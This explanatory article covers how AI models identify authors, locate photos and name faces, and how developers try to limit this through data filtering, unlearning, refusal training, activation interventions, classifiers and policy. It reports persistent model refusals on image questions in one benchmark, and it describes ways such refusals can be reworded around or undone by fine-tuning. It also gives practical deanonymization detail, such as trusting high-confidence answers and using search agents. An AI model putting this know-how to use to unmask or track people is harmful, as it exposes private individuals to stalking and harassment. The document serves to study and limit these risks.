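# Removing or refusing: how developers can limit the ability of AI models to identify people, places and authors

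## Abilities that come with pretraining, and four ways to limit them

Large AI models can often tell who wrote an unsigned text, where a photo was taken, or who is in it. They learn this mostly as a by-product of training to predict text and match pictures with captions, because the text and captions contain names. A developer who wants to limit the ability can keep the model from learning it, remove it from the finished model, block it inside the model as it runs, or leave it in place and train the model to decline such requests.

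In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who had written them. The model answered with her name. Piper had memory turned off and was using the chat service's incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and Piper got it again through the API, which lets programmers query a model without the chat application. OpenAI's ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias for the same passage, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander, she writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, her essay for The Argument.

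Piper concedes that a passage of political commentary narrows the field of possible authors a good deal. She found it stranger that Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a fifteen-year-old college application essay, and from about 500 words of a fantasy novel. The model failed on friends of hers who publish little under their own names, though some of its wrong guesses were other people in the same circle. The columnist Megan McArdle tried something similar with an unpublished science fiction novel and was identified after 1,132 words, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). Writers with long public records who test themselves are a skewed sample, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) have since run the test at scale in *Frontier models need only one text*. Without web access or a list of candidates, the newer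 Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews.

### How prediction teaches identification

A language model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The intermediate numbers in that computation, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

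In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through huge amounts of text, and an algorithm keeps shifting the weights so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. The quantity that the algorithm pushes down is the loss. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token. A loss of 0 would mean perfect foresight. A loss of 3.0, in natural logarithms, is about what a model incurs when it wavers between twenty equally likely tokens.

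The formula has no term for authors, but authors differ in what they believe and how they express it, so a model that infers from the opening lines who is probably writing will predict the rest better. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small-scale example. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author of one of three types: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without labelling the authors. A simple linear classifier then recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of a new article. The network also used this information. When Andreas started it from the average internal state for one type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type.

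Identifying authors can involve thousands of prose styles, far more than the three types of believer. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that task. The researchers trained small models from scratch on eight novelists, including Austen, Dickens and Twain, with one model and 643,041 tokens for each. They then measured each model's loss on books it had not seen. In all ten repetitions, every author's unseen book had its lowest loss under that author's own model. They also tested which features distinguish an author's style. Models given only content words still separated six of the eight authors reliably, models given only function words such as "the" and "of" separated five, and models given only sequences of parts of speech separated three. Style seems to be spread across many features of a text, which is a problem for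 developers hoping to find one thing to delete.

These small models tell authors apart but cannot name them. Telling authors apart doesn't require a separate model for each one, either. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) got useful evidence of shared authorship from the word probabilities of a single pretrained model that nobody had trained for the task. Models presumably learn authors' names from the web, where articles have bylines and comments have usernames. Linking a name to a writing style helps a model predict the text from the name and the name from the text. Pretraining has therefore already made the author's name a likely answer to "Who wrote this?" The findings of Desai and colleagues fit this account, since accuracy rises with how much of a person's writing a model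 has plausibly seen. They also found that models use subject matter and references as well as style.

Captions link pictures to names, much as bylines link texts to their authors. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption belong together and less similar when they do not. Learning to link a senator's name to her face helps CLIP match her photo with a caption that names her, and learning to link a city's name to its skyline helps in the same way. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that OpenAI's researchers noticed during development that CLIP recognised many places. They also found that it could identify celebrities by name with no face dataset beyond its pretraining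 data, and they expected the number of photos needed per person to keep falling as models improved.

A controlled experiment by Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, links the ability directly to the captions. The researchers started with 2.8 million captioned images in which general words such as "actor" replaced names. They added named photos of 100 celebrities, left out another 100, and trained CLIP models on these images. They then showed each model up to 30 photos of each person and had it choose among 1,000 names for each photo. They counted a person as recognised if the model's most frequent choice was correct for at least one of 21 prompt wordings. With 75 captioned photos per person in the training data, the models recognised more than 95% of the people included and fewer than 2% of those left out. With ten photos per person, they recognised about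 two-thirds of the people included. One of the models recognised a quarter of them after training on a single photo of each. The criterion is generous, but the gap between the two groups is hard to explain any other way.

The evidence on places is less direct. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) studied models that had not been trained to locate photos. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activations, and scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Models trained on pictures and text together reached 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes, while the average for picture-only models mostly stayed below 0.3. A model with 600 million weights that had learned from captions beat a picture-only model with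 7 billion trained on the same dataset. Large picture-only models still learn some geography, so captions cannot be the only source of this ability.

Chat models that accept images often inherit these abilities. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, connects a language model to a CLIP image network whose weights are left unchanged, and Google's Gemma 3 uses a similar network in the same way. The image network therefore keeps what it learned from captions, however developers later change the language model.

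### Knowledge, ability and disposition

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training then shapes its behavior and turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and they reinforce the answers that people prefer. When a model refuses a request, it usually learned to do so at this stage.

That a model "knows" Piper's style, "can" identify her and "will" identify her are three different claims. Knowledge here means information in the weights that some procedure can draw out. A model has a latent ability if it succeeds at a task when given the right input, whether or not it normally displays that ability. A disposition is what the model does by default when asked.

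A model can know of someone without being able to identify them. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate its familiarity with Reddit accounts from 0 to 3, given only their usernames, and separately had it identify accounts from their comments. Of 565 accounts, it rated 219 as familiar but failed to identify them. It also identified 31 that it did not rate as familiar, so a model's own rating is only a rough gauge of what the weights contain. Faces allow a more direct check, because a model can be asked whether a face belongs to a named person without having to produce the name itself. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested two models this way on famous faces. Kimi-K3 answered yes to the right name 87.5% of the time and to a wrong one 10% of the time; for Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 82.5% and 0%.

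Whether information in a model reaches its output also depends on the input. When Locatelli and colleagues showed Gemma 3 a photo with no question attached, their probe could read the location from the early layers of the language model but not from the later ones. Adding a request for coordinates made the decline in the later layers much smaller. The amount of reasoning matters too. When it reasoned briefly, Fable 5.2 identified 8% of comments from accounts it rated a little familiar, compared with 38% at its highest setting, though these figures come from only 19 accounts. A wrong answer is therefore evidence that a model lacks an ability only after elicitation, a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance.

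A model's denials and refusals can be even more misleading about its abilities. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 said in one anonymous chat that it knew nothing about him, then named him from his writing in another. Piper needed a longer prompt for her college essay because the model was reluctant to identify a student applying to college. *MMPB* (2025), a test of how well models adapt to individual users, reports persistent refusals from GPT-4o and the Claude models when they were asked about people in images. Those refusals do not show whether the models would have named the people correctly. The software around a model can also change its default behavior. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it gave no answer on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 when they used the same model through an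 API.

### Four points at which a developer can step in

The earliest method is data filtering, in which the developer removes documents or individual tokens from the pretraining data so that the model does not learn the ability. For identification, that might mean removing bylines from articles or names from captions. A developer who later wants to change what was removed has to pretrain the model again.

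Unlearning is applied to a model that already has the ability. The developer defines a forget domain and a retain domain, then changes the model's weights until it performs worse on the first while still performing well on the second. For example, the forget domain could be identifying private individuals by their faces, and the retain domain could be describing clothing and facial expressions.

Refusal training is part of post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on requests paired with a polite refusal, or reward it for declining, until it declines similar requests by default, although the underlying ability stays in the weights.

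A representation-level intervention acts on a model's activations. Software can suppress the internal pattern that represents, for example, a person's identity while the model is running, before it affects the answer. Developers can also train this suppression into the weights, so that it is part of the model and doesn't depend on separate software.

Developers can use more than one of these methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", in which companies combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it at release, because anyone can download the weights, run the model and train it further.

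Filtering and unlearning also don't prevent a model from identifying people through online searches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave a model internet access and had it extract clues from pseudonymous posts, search for candidates and check the matches. A model can do this even for someone it never encountered in training.

### Robustness, side effects and verifiability

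Researchers have mostly tested removal methods on medical or weapons knowledge, so their results apply to identification only by analogy. A model's weights may store a fact about a virus quite differently from the ability to recognize someone's prose. Three properties matter for any method, whatever the target.

Robustness is the amount of effort it takes to bring the ability back. Someone who can only send prompts might try rewording a request or supplying a pretext, while someone who holds the weights can fine-tune them. In a relearning test, the tester simulates this second approach by fine-tuning the treated model on data from the forget domain and recording how much training it takes to restore the ability. A safeguard that is strong against prompting can be nearly worthless against fine-tuning.

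Side effects are what users lose besides the ability itself, such as performance in the retain domain or answers to harmless requests that the model now refuses. An editor may want help matching a columnist's voice, and a traveller may want to know which cathedral is in an old family photo. Both requests rely on associations that models can also use to identify people and places.

Verifiability is the extent to which an outsider can establish that an ability has been removed and not just hidden. An outsider with the weights can probe the activations and test whether further training restores the ability. An outsider with only chat access sees a refusal or a wrong name, and several different methods could have produced either. This became a practical problem when Opus 4.8 responded to identification requests differently from Opus 4.7.

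## How well models name authors, places and people

To tell whether a method has removed an ability, researchers first have to measure how strong the ability was. They now have a large and careful test of how well models name authors. The tests for places are smaller, and there are hardly any measurements of how well models identify the faces of people who are not famous.

### Naming an author from a single text

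A model that names the author of a well-known essay may have been trained on a copy with the byline. To rule this out, Desai and colleagues used 18,677 texts that had never been public or had only just appeared. Most are the 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that keeps its reviewers' names secret. Hal Daumé III, a co-author, had access to these reviews because he had co-chaired the conference's programme. He ran that part of the study alone so that his colleagues never saw them. Six researchers, four of whom co-wrote the study, contributed another 398 of their own confidential reviews. The remaining texts are journal reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments that appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its knowledge cutoff is in June, before any of these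 remaining texts appeared.

The researchers removed bylines and other direct identifiers, then gave each model one text at a time, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples. They asked the model for a name, a confidence level and the evidence, and told it to answer even when unsure. The table shows the percentage of texts whose author each model named correctly.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
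|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Contributed private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Recent papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Recent stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Recent Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Recent journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

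Some of the scoring was slightly generous. For the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and Fable 5.2's score falls to 50% if only exact matches count. For papers, they accepted the name of any co-author. For Reddit, the model had to give the exact username.

Fable 5.2 scored low on journal reviews partly because of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the others. It named the reviewer for 78% of 90 reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals, which tend to use prominent experts.

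Some reviewers reveal who they are by citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the 106 journal reviews with such citations, compared with 17% of the rest. Desai and colleagues did not make the same comparison for the ICML reviews because they would have needed to amend their ethics approval, so self-citations may account for an unknown part of the 55%. Reviewers who want to stay anonymous can leave out their own papers more easily than they can change how they argue.

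DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the authorship test, named just 5.4% of the ICML reviewers. It is a poor guide to how much of this ability developers would have to remove from the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also open-weight, scored 83% in the same study's separate test of telling AI prose from human prose, compared with 71% for V4.1 Flash, and it might also be better at naming authors. The leading closed models are improving quickly. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older.

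### Who is recognisable

Models are much more likely to name some writers than others. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on Reddit comments and counted how often each account had posted or commented in the same subreddit, a forum on one subject, over the 12 months to May 2026. The model identified 2% of comments from accounts with no activity in that period, 13% from those with up to 50 posts, 33% from those with 51 to 200, 54% from those with 201 to 500, and 69% from those with more than 500.

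Fable 5.2 also identified fiction writers more often when they were more famous. The researchers measured fame by a writer's number of ratings on Goodreads, a book review site. The model named the right author for 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile, half of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by writers with more than 10,000.

Very active users write a disproportionate share of Reddit comments, so the 31% in the table overstates the risk to a typical account. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the users at least once. It identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum on the C++ programming language but only 13% in one on anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may take more training data from programming forums because it helps their models write code.

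Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models to see how much of a person's writing it contains, so the researchers instead used the model's ratings of its familiarity with each person, averaging two ratings per person. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its successes better than posting activity did. In a random pair of accounts, one that the model identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher activity about 78% of the time.

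One model's ratings also predict another model's accuracy, so they seem to reflect how much a person has published, not just the quirks of one model. A high rating does not guarantee a correct answer, but a rating near 0 makes one unlikely.

A model is more useful for unmasking writers if its stated confidence shows which of its answers are likely to be right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of 80% or more. A user can therefore ignore answers below 25% confidence and mostly trust the rest, which makes the model more useful for this purpose than its average accuracy of 27% on those texts suggests. The same rule works less well for GPT-6.1 Sol and the two Gemini models in the study, whose answers with at least 25% confidence were right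 just over half the time. It is useless for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gave a confidence of at least 25% for 72% of its answers but got only 7% of those right.

Extra reasoning mainly helps with people who are slightly familiar to a model. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, most of the gain came at the highest effort setting. More effort made almost no difference for very familiar accounts, where accuracy stayed near 90%. For unfamiliar accounts, the model identified no comments until the highest setting, where it identified 8%. The researchers ran this comparison through Claude Code, where Fable 5.2 leaves more questions unanswered, so the exact percentages may differ when the model is used in other ways.

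Asking a model the same question again helps less than raising its reasoning setting. Over five runs on 1,240 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time on 25% and wrong every time on 63%. Someone who could always pick out a correct answer when the five included one would have raised the success rate from about 30% to 37%. A test of whether a developer has removed the ability should therefore use the highest reasoning setting, especially for people with a small public record.

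### Unmasking people by search

Lermen and colleagues report recall and precision for their search-based systems, which do not depend on what a model remembers. Recall is the share of people whom the system identifies correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. A system can raise its precision by declining to answer in doubtful cases, but this lowers its recall.

In one test, researchers gave an agent (a model that can run a series of web searches by itself) summaries of what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had revealed about themselves, with names and links removed. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% at 90% precision, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think a skilled investigator could find the same clues but would need hours for each person, so the main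 change is that identification is cheaper.

In a second test, the system started from a person's LinkedIn profile and searched a fixed pool for their Hacker News account. It summarised the accounts, narrowed them down to the most similar ones, compared those in detail and estimated how likely the best match was to be correct. It reached 68% recall at 90% precision with 1,000 accounts in the pool. Recall was still 55% with 89,000 accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

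These people had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News accounts, and Lermen and colleagues say that such users are probably easier to identify than average. People who reveal more are also much easier to identify. When the system tried to match Reddit users using only their opinions of films, it found 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both halves of the data and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, again at 90% precision.

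The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists from a collection that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have identified nine of the scientists, but nobody could confirm the matches, so this result is less certain than the others.

Systems can also match an anonymous text to others by the same author. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a language model compare an anonymous text with candidate texts in successive rounds. On anonymised reviews, the method found texts by the same author in pools of tens of thousands far more often than chance.

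The single-text test and the search-based tests measure risks to different people. A prolific blogger who never mentions her job or home town is exposed to a model that has learned her style. Someone who has published nothing under his own name, but whose posts mention an unusual career, is more exposed to search.

### Locating photos

Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, often has to work out where a photo or video was taken, and has tested chatbots on this task. In 2023, it found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot imitated the methods of human investigators but could not locate photos on its own. By June 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had outperformed Google Lens, a standard tool for this work, in a test on 25 of the Bellingcat staff's holiday photos.

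Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the test with 20 of those photos and reported the results in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google's AI Mode did best, and only it recognised the Dutch town of Noordwijk in a photo of a beach hotel with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. GPT-5 placed the same beach in France and did worse overall than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high. A newer model can therefore be worse at geolocation even when its developer has not announced any attempt to limit the ability.

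The latest round, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), was harder. It used 52 photos that had never been online and allowed each model only one set of coordinates per photo. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 kilometres of the right spot. Several models placed at least ten within one kilometre, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

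How well models appear to locate photos depends on how their answers are scored. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It had compared them with players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a Google Street View image comes from. The game rewards players for finding the right region, but an answer 5 kilometres away gets nearly as many points as one 500 metres away. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, which gives the same credit for every tenfold reduction in distance, whether from 500 kilometres to 50 or from 5 kilometres to 500 metres. This difference matters for privacy because an answer within 25 kilometres may reveal which city someone lives in, but a stalker would need to know the street.

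Holiday photos and street scenes also differ from the pictures people take at home. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, including selfies and pictures of private houses and gardens. They tested 11 models and compared them with untrained people who could use Google Maps and Street View. The models were consistently more accurate, with an average error up to 21 times smaller. Professional investigators would have done better than these participants. The researchers also assumed that an attacker's model could zoom into images and search the web, so the results do not isolate what the models learned in training.

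Privacy International's February 2026 report, *Nowhere to Hide?*, also warns that widely available models can locate personal photos even after someone has removed the GPS data that phones store with them. The immediate risks it lists include covert surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The organisation worked with researchers from three universities, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute.

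### Naming faces

Faces are harder to test because some of the most capable models decline to name people in images, as the *MMPB* test found. Much of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, and it is uneven. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers asked InternVL3.5 to name the person in each photo. The version with 14 billion weights recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photos of each. It recognised the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four, and never recognised Lionel Messi or J-Hope of the Korean band BTS. The researchers dropped a planned experiment on faces as a result.

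Kimi-K3 did much better with famous faces in *Mandela-Bench*, but that test supplied the name. *FaceXBench* (2025) also makes the task easier, by offering four possible answers. A model that can pick a name from a list may still fail to produce it without help, so neither format measures how often a stranger with only a photo would get a name from the model.

A model's training data seems to matter more than its general skill with images. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) describes a model trained on video with sound and text. It recognised fewer than 11% of celebrities, while CLIP did well on the same people. The video-trained model reliably recognised only very famous celebrities, such as Oprah Winfrey and Justin Bieber. The researchers attributed this to their training method and data, and suggested that models trained on captioned web images may be a greater privacy concern. This fits the controlled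 experiment on captions by Hintersdorf and colleagues.

*NAMESAKES* (2026), a larger study, tested the reverse task. It gave image generators 1,269 names from Wikipedia and measured how closely the faces they drew resembled the real people. The resemblance was closer for people whose Wikipedia pages had more views. For the least famous tenth, a simple classifier using the models' output did about as well as guessing at telling the real names from slightly altered ones. Drawing a face from a name is only a stand-in for naming a face, and a model may be able to do one without the other. Even the least famous people in the test were well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

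None of these studies tested private individuals, so the size of the risk to them is unknown. The nearest evidence is from Hintersdorf and colleagues, whose models learned to recognise most people from ten captioned photos of each. This suggests that fame matters only because it increases the number of captioned photos of a person. A local official or an amateur athlete may well have ten such photos on the web. But those models were small and only had to choose a name from a list, so the result may not hold for a commercial model that has to produce a name without one.

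### Recall of stored links and inference from clues

A model can arrive at a name by recall or by inference. In recall (not the statistical measure above), it retrieves a link stored during training, such as the link between a face and a name. In inference, it combines clues in the input with general knowledge to work out an answer it may never have stored. A model can name the Eiffel Tower from a photo by recall alone. For a photo of an unremarkable suburb, it might narrow down the country from the language on a sign and the region from the trees.

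Naming faces depends almost entirely on recall, because no one can deduce a name from a face. The setting can at most narrow the choice. InternVL3.5 twice mistook Messi for Ronaldo, and it suggested four other Korean names for J-Hope. These errors suggest that the model recognised roughly what sort of celebrity it was seeing but had not stored the person's identity.

Naming an author also depends mostly on recall, in this case of the person rather than the text. Fable 5.2 could not have memorised confidential reviews, yet it rarely named a reviewer it had no information about. Inference can first narrow the list of candidates. Desai and colleagues describe a review for *Nature Sustainability* whose author mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 cited that remark, a specialised argument about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native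 phrasing. It then gave the right name with 27% confidence. The clues pointed to a handful of specialists, but the model still needed information about who they were. For a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, it relied on her characteristic combination of sentence structure and subject, and its confidence was 93%.

Desai and colleagues favour recall over inference as the main explanation for the gains from extra reasoning. In ordinary factual questions, reasoning helps models retrieve rare facts more than common ones, and the same may be true of writers whom a model barely knows. The explanations that models give are not enough to distinguish recall from inference, because a model can recognise a writer first and find reasons afterwards. The search systems of Lermen and colleagues are a clearer case of inference, since they collect facts from posts and look up who fits them.

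Models seem to identify where everyday photos were taken largely by inference. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, Postma mentions signs, vegetation, architecture and languages among the clues that models use, and says that models sometimes notice features he might not recognise immediately. Experiments by Luo and colleagues support this. Models built to reason at length did much better than the others, and the others improved significantly when prompted to reason step by step.

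Models may still rely more on recall to locate photos than these results suggest. Even if a photo is unpublished, a model may have seen other pictures of the same street. James Hays, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, has worked with a GeoGuessr world champion on a dataset for testing models' reasoning as well as their accuracy. Such tests could help, though outsiders can see only a closed model's explanation, not the process behind it.

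What a developer would have to remove depends on how much a model relies on recall and how much on inference. If the link between a face and a name is removed, the model cannot name the person from the face alone. But a model with no stored knowledge of a particular street can still use its signs to infer where it is. Preventing this would require removing knowledge of languages, plants and buildings that people use for many other purposes.

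## The case for keeping the ability and training refusals

A rescue team might ask a model where a photo of a mountainside was taken to find an injured hiker. A man might ask the same question about the same photo to find the ex-wife who took it. Supporters of refusal training argue that what makes one request acceptable and the other dangerous isn't in the photo, so removing the model's ability to locate photos would take it away from both users. A developer who keeps the ability can still decide whom the model should help, and can change that decision later without pretraining a new model.

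### How developers train a refusal

Training usually begins with example dialogues, written by staff or by a model following their instructions. Each pairs a request such as "Who is the woman in this photo?" with the desired reply, perhaps a description of the scene and a sentence declining to name her. Developers then fine-tune the model on these dialogues with the same loss as in pretraining, but count only the tokens of the reply. The examples also have to include similar requests that the model should answer in full, such as a question about who painted the portrait on the wall behind her. Otherwise the model may learn to decline any question about a picture that contains the word "who".

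Example dialogues contain good replies but no bad ones. Preference optimisation adds the bad ones by training on two replies to the same request, with a label for the better one. A common version is direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log π(r|x)/π₀(r|x) − log π(n|x)/π₀(n|x) ] ).

Here x is the request, r is the preferred reply (a refusal) and n is the rejected one (the name). π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the name by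 15, the loss falls to about 0.13 with β at 0.1.

The formula has no term for the information stored in the model. The loss falls once the model is unlikely to give the name in response to requests like those in the training set, and a small change to the weights that affects only such requests is enough. This helps explain why refusal training can leave a model's other uses mostly intact. It also suggests why a differently worded request can get a different response.

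Because examples cannot cover every case, developers also write rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, includes commitments on privacy and mass surveillance. In late 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a way to train models to use such rules. Trainers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy, and the model reasons its way to an answer. A second model picks out the answers that follow the policy. The trainers then remove the policy text from these examples and fine-tune the model on them, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. Next, the second model scores new answers during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way can consider whether the user seems to be following someone before it identifies where a photo was taken.

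Developers can also use a system prompt, which gives the model instructions at the start of each conversation. In 2024 Anthropic published prompts that instructed Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind". Claude could describe people and identify them from a name tag or caption, but not from their faces. If a user supplied a name, Claude could talk about that person without confirming that they were the one in the picture. A prompt can state this distinction between faces and captions in a few sentences. To build the same distinction into the weights, an engineer would first have to find where the model stores the links from faces to names and from captions to names.

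Developers can also add safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers. A classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that reads the request, the answer or both and estimates how likely they are to break a rule. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software blocks the exchange. A lower threshold stops more abuse but also blocks more innocent users.

Companies also watch for patterns across an account, such as a user who submits hundreds of forum posts and asks who wrote each one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, slow down or suspend users it suspects of violations. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers violations of every kind, so it does not show how many people were caught trying to unmask someone. Monitoring for patterns is also poorly suited to catching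 a stalker, who may need to ask only once.

### The same question from different people

In April 2025, after users discovered how well its o3 model could work out where photos were taken, OpenAI defended the ability by citing its legitimate uses. In a statement reprinted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo*, the company wrote that visual reasoning made o3 and o4-mini more helpful in accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response". OpenAI also said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards meant to stop them from identifying private individuals in images, and was monitoring for abuse of its privacy policies.

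None of the three clearly covers a request to say where an ordinary photo was taken. PetaPixel's staff gave ChatGPT eight of their own pictures, including a hillside neighbourhood in Medellín and snow-covered flats in Istanbul, and it suggested a location for each. Kelsey Piper gave o3 a family holiday photo of sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and it guessed the right beach. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* relays her objection that a stalker needs only the location, which a rule about "private or sensitive information" may not cover. OpenAI could widen its rule to address this, but the rule would then have to cover photos of beaches, which a great many people ask about for ordinary reasons.

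A month later, OpenAI demonstrated the same ability to professionals at an event in St. Louis. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a company representative showed o3 placing a street-level image in a specific district in Bulgaria. The model also used the genus of a rabbit and the type of grass in a NASA picture to work out that the picture came from Cape Canaveral. The representative told the audience that models with no explicit training for this kind of work could outperform highly specialised ones. The demonstration is good evidence that the ability has legitimate buyers. It also shows that OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping the ability, which is a reason for some caution about the company's account of the risks.

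Journalists, such as Bellingcat's investigators, also need to check whether an event happened where someone claims it did. Identifying authors has an even longer history of legitimate use. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often Alexander Hamilton and James Madison used common words such as "upon", and concluded that Madison had written the twelve disputed *Federalist* papers. A historian who asks a model about an unsigned pamphlet from the 1780s is doing the same kind of work, and nobody needs protection from the answer. A written rule can allow that request and forbid the same question about last month's whistleblower complaint. Removing the ability to recognise prose styles would probably make the model worse at answering both questions.

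The case for keeping the ability is strongest for everyday photos. Models seem to locate these mostly by inference from general knowledge, so deleting the ability would also deprive users of a good deal of that knowledge. The case is weaker for faces, because few people would miss the stored link between a private person's face and their name.

A rule that depends on context works as intended only if users describe that context truthfully. A stalker can give the same explanation as a rescue team, and a model in an ordinary chat cannot check either claim, so it has to apply the same default to everyone. Developers can reduce this problem by checking users in advance. Anthropic does this for certain work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, where approved users may get adjusted safeguards. Neither programme is about identification, but if a similar one were set up for it, a search-and-rescue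 service could apply.

Once access depends on who the user is, however, the developer has less reason to leave the ability in the public model. It could offer the public an edited model and give approved organisations the original. Supporters of refusals would answer that a second model costs money to make, test and run, and that most people with a good reason to ask, such as someone sorting a dead parent's photographs, will never apply for special access. That answer is convincing for holiday photos, but less so for the faces of private individuals, where it's harder to think of many people the scheme would leave out.

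### What the companies' rules cover

Anthropic has the most specific rules on anonymity. Its current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the company's terms. Users may not "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. They also may not track people without consent, including through facial recognition. The policy still allows journalism, authorised security research and some legal research, as long as they do not serve the forbidden purposes.

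Whether a request breaks the rule on unmasking depends on the user's purpose. An author who pastes in a hostile peer review and asks who wrote it, only out of curiosity, may not be breaking the rule, but the reviewer still loses her anonymity. How exposed she is then depends on what the author does next, which the company is unlikely to find out.

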